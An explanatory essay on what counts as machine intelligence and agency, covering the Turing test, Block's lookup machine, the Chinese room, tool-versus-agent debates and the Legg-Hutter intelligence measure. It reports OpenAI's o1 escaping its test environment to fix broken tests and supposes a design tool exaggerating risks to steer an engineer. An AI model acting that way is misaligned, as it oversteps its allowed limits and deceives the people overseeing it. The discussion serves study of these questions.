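*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, makes the same criticism of the test, that some human behaviour is unintelligent and some intelligent behaviour, such as doing long sums quickly and correctly, is not typical of humans. The program that won the first Loebner Prize, a 1991 competition based on the test, fooled people partly by imitating typing errors.

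Researchers also disagree about whether any machine has properly passed the Turing test. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could, and only one participant mistook the machine for a person. In an August 2026 revision, they still call claims of a pass premature. But they tested GPT-4, and Jones and Bergen's interrogators also usually recognised its successor, GPT-4o, as a machine. GPT-4's failure can't show that GPT-4.5 would fail under the same rules.

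Later studies have moved away from a single pass or fail. For *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 short tests of 37 AI systems. The tests covered conversation, word association, picture captions and visual tasks such as judging colours and spotting objects. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), judges read a story and two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by an AI. They had to tell the two apart, rate their confidence and explain their decision. The explanations are useful because fooling a judge with good reasoning is evidence of a different ability from fooling one with slang.

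These objections apply only to the test in which a machine has to behave like a person. Behaviour can still be evidence of intelligence, and Maria's tests also rely on it. When she gives the device a bend in the river with soft ground on one bank, she is checking whether it can solve the problem, not whether it could pass for human.

### A machine that only looks things up

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), thought that no behavioural test could be enough, even with perfect judges. To show this, he first improved on Turing's test. Suppose we call a machine intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone might type, at any point in a conversation. This definition doesn't depend on how gullible the judges are.

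Block then described a machine that meets this definition. A very large team writes out every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores all these conversations. When you type a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one, and prints the next line. When you answer, it finds those that begin with the three lines so far, and so on. The machine would converse as well as Aunt Bertha, but Block said that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because even a clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of earlier.

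Nobody could build it. Block used a rough figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words. An economical version of the machine stores one reply for every series of remarks that you might have made so far:

- after your first remark, it needs 10¹⁵ replies;
- after your second, it needs 10¹⁵ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁰;
- after your sixth, it needs 10⁹⁰.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even at one atom per reply, the machine would run out of atoms before your sixth remark. If you could choose from only a million sentences each time, it would still run out by your fourteenth.

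Block knew this and replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. If intelligence were just the ability to reply sensibly, any machine with that ability would be intelligent, whatever its material or size. His machine is a counterexample, so the definition is wrong. For the same reason, a chess player's moves alone are a poor guide to his skill. Block imagines a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

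 The man's moves are brilliant, but the brilliance belongs to the grandmasters.

A table of replies to every possible long conversation would be too big to build, so a real machine that copes with a conversation nobody could have foreseen can't be looking up its replies. A machine also can't look up the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before. Block's case therefore shows that behaviour can't define intelligence, but behaviour is still good evidence of intelligence if the test has far more possible questions than anyone could have stored answers to.

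A catalogue of stored answers could pass many tests. Suppose the footbridge device accepts 100 spans, five crowd loads, four kinds of soil and three budgets. That makes 100 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 6,000 possible requests, and a firm could store a drawing for each. Paul's suspicion about a catalogue is reasonable as long as Maria tests the device only on ordinary sites. Block also pointed out that a modest table combined with ELIZA's tricks might do as well in conversation as most people, because most people get bored and stop listening.

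Someone could try to save the definition by adding that the machine mustn't rely on an impossibly large search or store. McCarthy and his colleagues similarly excluded machines that try every answer. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to him, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if that is right, Maria would have to know which behaviour reveals a table, and knowing how the device works would help her choose her questions.

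Block's argument allows a machine to be intelligent without working like a brain. He imagined Martians who share our films and journals but turn out to process information quite differently, and he thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. We can look inside a machine to rule out a catalogue of stored answers, or a human designer replying by radio, without requiring one particular kind of mechanism.

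### The Chinese room

Suppose Paul opens the device and finds that it has no catalogue and works out each design step by step. He may still say that it doesn't understand any of the steps. The best-known argument for this view comes from the philosopher John Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980).

Searle was responding to programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burnt, and storms out without paying. A reader who is asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no without being told. Programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale could also answer such questions, so some people concluded that they understood the stories.

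Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out when he receives others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside are giving him stories and questions, or that he is returning answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand any of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because a program's rules for arranging symbols don't give the symbols a meaning.

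Searle's critics at Berkeley replied that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also thought it absurd that combining a man who doesn't understand Chinese with some bits of paper could produce understanding.

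McCarthy disagreed in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), where he called the man Mr Hyde and the process in the man's head Dr Jekyll. He wrote that everyone agrees Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll may, if he meets certain other conditions. Searle had anticipated this kind of reply. He said the part of the man that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another.

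That is true of what the man knows, but the question is whether the process knows more than he does. Searle's answer therefore comes close to assuming his conclusion. He made the same complaint about his critics, whose only reason for crediting the system with understanding was that its answers were good. Neither side can refute the other with the story alone.

The story also relies on our picture of a man with a rule book, which is misleading about scale. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion arithmetic steps to produce one word or part of a word. If the man did one step a second without stopping, he would need more than 6,000 years for that word. Searle's argument requires only that he could do it in principle. But we have no experience of anything like this, so our feeling that such a process obviously involves no understanding is weak evidence.

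### Whether input from a brain changes anything

Unlike Searle's room, which receives its questions on paper, the footbridge device receives them from a living brain. Someone might hope that the engineer's understanding is transmitted along with the signal.

Searle answered two similar suggestions. One was to put the computer in a robot with a television camera, so that it could see what its symbols referred to. He replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and the man wouldn't know where they came from. The other was to have the program simulate every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. In reply, Searle imagined the man opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, one for each connection in the brain. Chinese answers would come out, but he thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand them.

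Searle's reply about the camera also applies to the electrodes. They turn the engineer's brain activity into numbers, and a man in a room could follow rules for those numbers without understanding them, just as he does with Chinese. The engineer knows what she means by "bridge" whether she thinks the word or types it. Searle's argument is therefore just as right or wrong about thoughts as it is about typed requests.

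Brain input makes the device harder to test. Turing, who took the evidence for telepathy seriously, worried that a competitor in his game might read the interrogator's mind, so he suggested putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room". A good enough decoder would create the same problem without telepathy. If the engineer tests the device on a bridge she has already designed, it might pick up her answer along with her question. She can avoid this by typing the test problems or using ones she can't solve herself.

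### Solving without understanding

Searle's argument assumes that machines can solve problems, since the answers from his room are as good as a native speaker's. He objected to what he called "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind, but not to "weak AI", the use of computers as powerful tools for studying the mind.

If he is right, the device can design a footbridge that holds a crowd without understanding bridges. Rapaport (2022) points out in *Will AI Succeed?* that a computer programmed to write music in the style of Bach really writes music, good or bad, rather than merely simulating the writing of it. Likewise, a builder can build from the device's drawings. The Chinese room therefore doesn't defeat the argument that a computer answering thoughts is already an AI, as long as "AI" means a machine that does certain work. The argument fails if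 "AI" also requires understanding, and the people arguing would have to state that requirement.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought this search for a further ingredient was a mistake. In 1971 he described the intentional stance, which Rapaport defines as a way of understanding a system's behaviour in terms of its beliefs, desires and goals. Suppose Maria wants to predict what the device will do if the price of steel doubles. She could trace millions of steps through its program, or she could reason that it wants to stay within the budget, believes steel is now expensive, and so will probably choose timber. If such predictions keep succeeding, and no simpler method works as well, then in Dennett's view there is no further fact about whether the device, or the engineer, *really* believes anything.

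McCarthy said that even thermostats can have beliefs. Searle thought this was enough to refute any theory that implied it, because the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. Someone who takes Dennett's view can answer that we can predict a thermostat's behaviour just as easily from its wiring, so talking about its beliefs adds nothing, but that talking about beliefs helps a great deal in predicting a chess program or a person.

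Searle agreed that if a robot behaved just like a human being, and we knew nothing more about it, we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that it had a mind. He thought we should drop that supposition if we learned that the robot only follows a program. Dennett would see no reason to drop it, because predictions based on it would be as successful as before. Block's machine is awkward for Dennett, because we could predict its behaviour very well by treating it as Aunt Bertha, though he can reply that nobody will ever encounter such a machine.

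### Which evidence to ask for

Behaviour is the right test of capability. If the council wants to know whether the device can design a sound footbridge, Maria should give it new problems and have an outside engineer mark the results. She needs to know only enough about its mechanism to rule out a catalogue of stored designs or a hidden human designer. Success on problems whose answers nobody could have stored shows that the device has the ability. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability because, as Block noted, an intelligent machine might have been programmed to believe that acting intelligently was against its interests.

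To judge risk, the council should examine both the device's behaviour and its mechanism, because it needs to know what the device will do in cases nobody has tried. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply by studying the earlier ones. A device that calculates loads from the laws of mechanics will probably cope with an unusual flood, while one that imitates earlier drawings may not, and we can't tell which kind it is from a hundred good bridges on ordinary sites. If nobody can explain the mechanism, which Turing expected to be common with machines that learn, the council should test more widely and keep a human engineer checking the drawings. It needn't ask whether the device understands, since a badly designed bridge is equally dangerous either way.

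The engineer may also wonder whether the machine understands or feels anything. Conversation is poor evidence for this, especially from a model told to play a human character. Its mechanism would be better evidence if we had an accepted theory of which mechanisms produce a mind. Searle thought that a machine would need the same causal powers as a brain, and left it to science to find out which materials have them. McCarthy thought that the right process might be enough. Until somebody settles that disagreement, she has good reason to leave the question open, and the council can decide about the bridge without her answer.

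## Tell a tool from an agent

Paul has another reason for calling the footbridge device an instrument. The engineer decides that the town needs a bridge, and the device draws one and stops. Paul says that something that only answers other people's requests is a tool, however clever the drawings are.

The council should care whether he is right, because an agent may already have ordered the steel by the time someone finds its mistake, whereas a tool's mistake has no effect until somebody acts on it.

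### The case for tools

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known argument for Paul's view in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a review of a charity that worked on making future AI safe. He complained that the institute took for granted that an advanced AI would be an agent.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which he called "far more intelligent than I am" at planning routes. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the program to trick the driver, since it isn't trying to maximise anything by getting the driver to accept a route.

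Karnofsky compared the instructions for the two kinds of program. Both begin by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then displays that action, with its likely results and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Because the first step is the same, a tool can be as clever as an agent. The footbridge device fits his description of a tool. As with Ashby's amplifier, a person sets the goal and the machine selects.

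Karnofsky thought even an AGI could work this way. Some people had objected that it would have to act to collect data. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend what else to collect, so the footbridge device would suggest a soil survey instead of sending a drilling crew. Others expected people to build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories about making agents safe, so the remedy was to stop such people from launching agents. That may be the right remedy, but it doesn't show that tools would outcompete agents.

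### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that displaying the answer is harder than it sounds. Anyone can read a route on a map, but the full reason for a pawn move recommended by Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted. The designers therefore have to give the program a standard for selecting what to show.

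Suppose the footbridge device is told to choose the report that will prove most accurate. It might report that the town will never have a bridge at this site, because the council would believe it and give up, making the report accurate. If the device is told instead to choose the report that leads to the best bridge, it might exaggerate the risks of a beam so that the engineer accepts an arch. In both cases the device only displays a report, but it is acting, because it chooses the report for its effect on the reader.

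This objection applies to a device that chooses its words by predicting what people will do when they read them, but not to Google Maps or a bridge device that always shows its drawings, load calculations and next best designs. So Paul can't conclude that a device is a harmless tool just because it only outputs to a screen.

Yudkowsky also denied that software normally asks before it acts. A car adjusts its fuel mix and a computer moves data around its memory without asking anyone. We mostly notice the programs that do ask us things. His examples show that people leave out the approval step when it is more trouble than it is worth, though none of them is a dangerous agent.

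### Why agents might win

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that this would happen to tools in general. For example, when we ask Google Maps for directions, we really want to reach our destination without driving.

Requiring a person to approve everything also slows the work. Suppose the device takes ten minutes to design a bridge and the engineer takes fifty to check it. An infinitely fast device would shorten the hour to fifty minutes, but removing the engineer would shorten it to ten. The better the device gets, the more tempting it is to remove her. Gwern added that people who mostly approve a machine's decisions lose the skill to correct them, so her checks would also become less reliable.

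Gwern also argued that agents will be better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to calculate and when to run an experiment should learn more from the same resources than one that can't. He offered a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always limit itself to giving advice. He noted that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof compares only ability. An agent that can do everything a tool can, and more, also has more ways to cause harm, so a council might still reasonably prefer the tool.

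A tool might even recommend that its owner let it act as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that an AI is itself one of its owner's most useful resources, so the best plan will often be to let it act. If the engineer asks how to get the bridge finished soonest, the device may answer that it should order the steel itself. She can still refuse, but she will have to explain to the council why she chose a slower plan.

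### What the agents of 2025 and 2026 have shown

Gwern was right about demand. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes the widespread use of agents such as Claude Code, an Anthropic program that writes and runs software for its user. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who hopes for models that complete weeks-long tasks without human supervision. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on their book's website, that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and they make business sense.

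Karnofsky was right that developers can often separate calculating from acting. The same language model can show a command to its user or run it, depending on its harness, the software that feeds the model inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. He was also right that a very general tool could come before a capable agent. Chatbots could answer questions on almost any subject well before people could trust them with a long task.

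But a model can stray from its instructions even when nobody wants it to. Yudkowsky and Soares cite OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. They argue that training a model to be more effective also makes it more driven. The example supports a modest version of this claim. o1 went beyond what its testers expected in order to finish the task they had given it, which doesn't show that it had a separate goal. Gwern notes that GPT-3, which learned by predicting text, could imitate agents very well, so developers may get some agency without trying to build it.

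His prediction that people would drop out of the process has so far been less successful, partly because agents are unreliable. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor co-wrote a paper that suggests measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Suppose two devices each design 90 out of 100 bridges correctly. If the first fails only on soft ground, the council can give those sites to somebody else. If the second fails unpredictably, an engineer has to check all 100 designs. As long as agents fail like the second device, the engineer's checks are worth the delay.

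### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Karnofsky could describe the instructions in Google Maps because people wrote them. Nobody wrote the steps that a trained neural network follows, so we need a test that doesn't depend on reading them.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does count as one, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

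Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way otherwise. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 per cent. If it heads left, its chance is 30 per cent. We can test whether it is an agent as follows:

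1. Let the mouse learn from repeated trials, and record which way it heads.
2. Put the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time, and let the mouse learn about the change.
3. See whether it now heads left, which has become the better choice.
4. Make its choice of direction irrelevant, for instance by placing it on a random square whatever it does. Then move the cheese again. If the mouse was choosing its direction in order to get the cheese, it no longer has a reason to change.

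A thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most neural networks that learn by trial and error and then stop learning. Simple machines often get their apparent purpose from the people or the training that produced them.

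To test the footbridge device, we have to choose an outcome it might be trying to bring about, such as the town getting a bridge. Suppose the local contractor starts refusing to build arches, and the device receives records of the refusals. If it still draws an arch whenever that best fits the request, it fails the test, as the thermostat did. If it starts avoiding arches without being asked, or adds a note to persuade the contractor, it passes, and Paul should stop calling it a tool.

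The result may change if we include the device's training. If its makers trained it on designs that engineers had accepted, engineers with different tastes would have produced a different device. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar problem with systems that recommend online content. Kenton's co-author Tom Everitt had earlier proposed, with others, that developers reward such a system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if developers build the model from data on how users have reacted, the recommendations can still adapt to how content influences people. This supports Yudkowsky's point, because the system only displays content.

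The test is harder to apply to machines that take instructions. If the engineer mentions in her request that the contractor won't build arches, the device will draw something else. Google Maps also changes its route when it receives a report that a road has closed. It is unclear whether these systems have adapted their behaviour or followed the same rule with a new input. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues never define this difference. They show that Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent in one diagram of a mouse looking for cheese but not in another, although the two diagrams describe essentially the same situation.

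Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their method wrongly treats a person and a robot as a single agent when the two share a goal. So Paul can't use it to prove that the engineer and her device are one agent.

### How well does a goal predict what it does?

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They start from Dennett's intentional stance, on which we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict it. Their method has four steps:

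1. Suggest a goal, such as getting the cheese.
2. Work out how something with that goal would behave at each level of skill, from guessing to perfection, while assuming as little else as possible.
3. Find the level that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Measure how much better this prediction is than treating every action as equally likely.

For a single choice, the score is the average log probability that the best prediction gave to what the system did, minus the same average for blind guessing.

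Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction of its direction has an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A 50/50 guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. In bits, the unit we used for selection, the first two scores are about 0.28 and 1.

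A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because that behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make this score negative instead.

A thermostat can score as well as the perfect mouse on this measure. If the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and the thermostat always makes the right choice, it scores 0.69 for each choice. If somebody then replaces the heater with a cooler, it still scores 0.69, now for making the room worse every time. Kenton's test is about how a system would change, while this score measures only how well a goal predicts its present behaviour.

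Suppose the footbridge device can draw only an arch or a beam, and half of the requests call for each. If we take its goal to be drawing arches, it scores zero, because it draws them only half the time. But MacDermott and colleagues point out that when a system takes instructions, the goal has to include the instruction. If the goal is to draw whatever the request calls for, and the device always does, it scores 0.69, so a perfectly obedient tool can be as goal-directed as a perfect mouse.

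For Paul's purposes, we need to know whether the device has a goal beyond the request. We can find out by checking which of two goals better predicts its behaviour when they conflict. Suppose the engineer likes slender bridges, but at some sites a slender bridge would be too weak for the crowd she specified. If the device keeps drawing slender bridges at those sites, "get the engineer to accept" predicts its behaviour better than "meet her conditions". She should then trust it less, even if it has only ever drawn bridges.

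The score depends heavily on which goal is chosen. Any fully predictable machine gets the highest possible score for the goal of producing exactly the output it produces, which tells us nothing. Karnofsky had made a similar point about Google Maps, that one could fit a goal to any set of actions. The score also depends on how hard the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues tried their method on a small grid where a simulated agent had to reach a target without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the target, the score for reaching it fell, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. Similarly, a device that designs a stable bridge gives little evidence of a goal if almost any design would have stood.

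Nobody can yet calculate such a score for a device as complicated as the engineer's. The method requires trying many ways of behaving in the same environment, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that this may take too much computation in large problems. But Maria and Paul can still use the idea behind each test. They can change what happens to the device's drawings, and they can look for requests to which the device would respond differently depending on which of two possible goals it had.

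### Three ways to resist the talk of agents

In their influential 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, quoted on Wladawsky-Berger's blog (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have made it hard to reason clearly about advanced AI. They prefer to discuss capability and power separately. The footbridge device may be more capable than any engineer and still have no power to commission a bridge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

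This view doesn't depend on AI being weak. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes it as strange that the original essay attracted more interest after people were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5, and suggests that anyone persuaded by that disappointment may have misunderstood the essay. *AI is Not Normal Technology* attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, which could explain the popularity but isn't evidence against the essay. Gwern's argument is a better objection because it gives a reason why people might hand over power voluntarily. If checking becomes the slowest and most expensive part of the work, an organisation that keeps control will have to pay for that checking, while its competitors may not.

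In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) go further and call the discussion of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They see these models as a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Cosma Shalizi compare them to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies.

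The footbridge device is like a library in that it could hardly design an arch without the bridges that people drew before it. But if somebody connects the device to suppliers, it can order steel, which a library can't do. A bureaucracy can order steel, and it can pursue a goal for years after the officials who set the goal have retired. So a model could be both a social technology and an agent. Kenton and colleagues' own example of an agent, a firm that sets its prices, is also a social institution.

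Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, takes agents more seriously and wants developers to build something else. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would form theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. It would have no goals of its own. This is close to Karnofsky's tool, but with more attention to how the system chooses its answers. Its designers would still have to prevent predictions that come true because people believe them. It might also lose to agents in the market, as Gwern would expect. Bengio's partial solution is to use it as a guard, which wouldn't have to compete with the agents it watches. It would estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

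### Degrees of autonomy

Between a device that only draws and one that manages the whole project, there are many possible arrangements. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), rank them by what is left for the user to do:

| Level | The user's role | In the footbridge project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The engineer directs the work and asks for help when she wants it |
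| 2 | Collaborator | She and the device plan and design together |
| 3 | Consultant | The device leads and asks for her opinion |
| 4 | Approver | It asks her only before risky or important steps |
| 5 | Observer | She watches and can stop it |

The level depends on the task. The engineer is roughly an approver for the drawings alone, since the device does all the work and she accepts the result. She is an operator for the whole project, because she must arrange everything else. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that designers make separately from how capable the system is. Users of a coding agent can often make the same choice, by approving each command or letting the agent run.

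Another 2025 scale, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, ranks systems by how much of the program the model controls. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the top, the model writes and runs new code. The model that found the shortest tour of 20 cities by writing and running a page of code would rank near the top, even though it stopped once it had the answer. The scale based on the user's role is more useful for the council because it shows when someone will have a chance to catch a mistake.

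### Intelligence without agency, and agency without intelligence

None of these levels measures how intelligent a system is. Ashby's homeostat tried random settings until its needles settled at the centre. If somebody reversed one of its connections and the needles swung away, it started trying settings again. It adapted when the effects of its actions changed, which the thermostat can't do. There is a good case for calling it an agent by Kenton's definition, but it had almost no intelligence, since it could only search blindly for a setting that worked.

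The footbridge device could be the opposite. Suppose it designs road bridges and school timetables as well as a competent person would, but stops after giving each answer and shows no sign of choosing answers for their effect on the reader. Then it is both a tool, as Paul says, and an AI, as Maria says. The engineer supplies its goals, but that doesn't affect how well it solves the problems she gives it.

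The same solver can also change from a tool into an agent. If a programmer connects it to the steel suppliers and tells it to keep working until the bridge is open, it may become an agent in an afternoon without getting any better at designing bridges.

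## Choose a measure that needs no comparison with people

A programmer can turn the footbridge device into an agent without making it any cleverer, so Maria and Paul still can't say how clever it is. An IQ score is only a person's rank within a large group. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, thought such comparisons would work badly for machines, because one machine may be thousands of times better than another and the group changes with every new product. They wanted a score that didn't depend on what anyone else could do.

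Legg and Hutter began with psychologists' definitions of intelligence. Most of these mention both success at something and unpredictable surroundings, so they concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned that sentence into a formula.

### A sum over every environment

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, somebody tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, winning a dollar if it is right. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. Chess and a commission for a footbridge also fit this pattern.

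The word "agent" is wider here than it was when we separated tools from agents. Legg and Hutter apply it to anything that takes inputs and returns outputs, even a machine that acts at random, so a device that draws a bridge and stops still gets a score. That score is its universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

- Υ (upsilon) is the score.
- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action from everything that has happened so far.
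- μ is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, called the reference machine.

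Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter needed weights of some kind because E has infinitely many members, and they favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. If you ask people what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone will say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but the next number it gives is 58. We think 10 is the intelligent answer because its rule is simpler, and the weights give higher scores to agents that expect simple rules.

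Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 3, 5 and 8 bits, and two agents try all three:

| Complexity | Weight | A's reward | A's reward × weight | B's reward | B's reward × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.1125 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.0063 | 0.9 | 0.0281 |
| 8 | 1/256 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0039 |
| Total | | | 0.119 | | 0.095 |

B does better in two of the three environments, but A gets the higher overall score because it does much better in the simplest one, which has 32 times the weight of the most complex.

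Deep Blue would get a very low score. It does well at chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and the program can't exploit even the simplest pattern in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. The thought-driven calculator would do badly for the same reason, and so would the footbridge device if it can only design footbridges. A device that can also handle road bridges, school timetables and problems nobody has shown it before should score much higher.

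### Why nobody can calculate it

To find an environment's complexity, we would have to know that we had the shortest program that describes it. We could try running all the shorter programs, but some of them never stop, and there is no general method for identifying which ones. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) counts this as one of the measure's two major limitations.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. No set of checks can prove that an endless sequence of digits is random, because it may follow a pattern that nobody has thought to look for. But defining "random" as "passes our checks" would be a mistake, since somebody could then design a patterned sequence that passes. Legg and Hutter think we should likewise keep the ideal definition of intelligence and look for better tests.

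One such test would generate programs at random, put the agent in the environment that each program describes, and weight its rewards by the program's length. Legg and Veness (2011) built a prototype in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Another test could replace K with a measure by Leonid Levin that can be calculated because it also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo used Levin's measure to grade letter-sequence puzzles. The sequence "a, d, g, j" continues with "m" and has a complexity of 9, while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" continues with "g" and has a complexity of 12. When people took his test, the results looked reasonable.

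This is a good answer to the objection that the definition is useless, but it doesn't help the council much. Hardly any randomly generated program describes something like a river, so the council would learn little about the device's bridges even from an accurate estimate of its universal intelligence.

### Why the order can flip

Choosing a reference machine is like choosing a programming language. A rule that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. Suppose that on a different reference machine our three environments have complexities of 5, 3 and 4. The rewards are the same as before, but the totals are now:

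- A: 0.9/32 + 0.2/8 + 0/16 = 0.053
- B: 0.5/32 + 0.9/8 + 1/16 = 0.191

B now wins easily, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the order of agents, but they thought the effect was limited. Any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so changing the machine can't change any complexity by more than the length of that program. They expected the choice between two simple machines to make little difference for very capable agents. That may be true, but a few bits are enough to reorder less capable agents. No complexity in our example changed by more than four bits, and a real translation program would be much longer than that.

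*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the problem is worse than this. It describes an environment in which the agent's first action brings either full reward for ever or none at all. Some reference machines give this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. With such a machine, an agent that happens to start with the right action scores more than 0.999, and one that doesn't scores less than 0.001, however clever either is afterwards.

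They also proved that for any program, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close as we like to the highest possible. For the program that does nothing, this machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts, then stops all rewards forever.

Leike and Hutter agree that such reference machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. We could require short translators to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to rank all the machines by how easily they can imitate one another, and found that his method never produces a final ranking.

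The weights matter even when one agent seems simply better than another. If A had beaten B in all three of our environments, A would have won on any reference machine. But Leike and Hutter proved that when we count every environment a computer can describe, no agent can do at least as well as a rival everywhere and better somewhere, however stupid the rival is. This is because there is always an environment that rewards exactly what the stupid agent does at the point where the two first differ, and punishes anything else.

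Other critics object to the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. Equal weights would be no better, though, because all agents would tie. By the No Free Lunch theorem, any two methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same.

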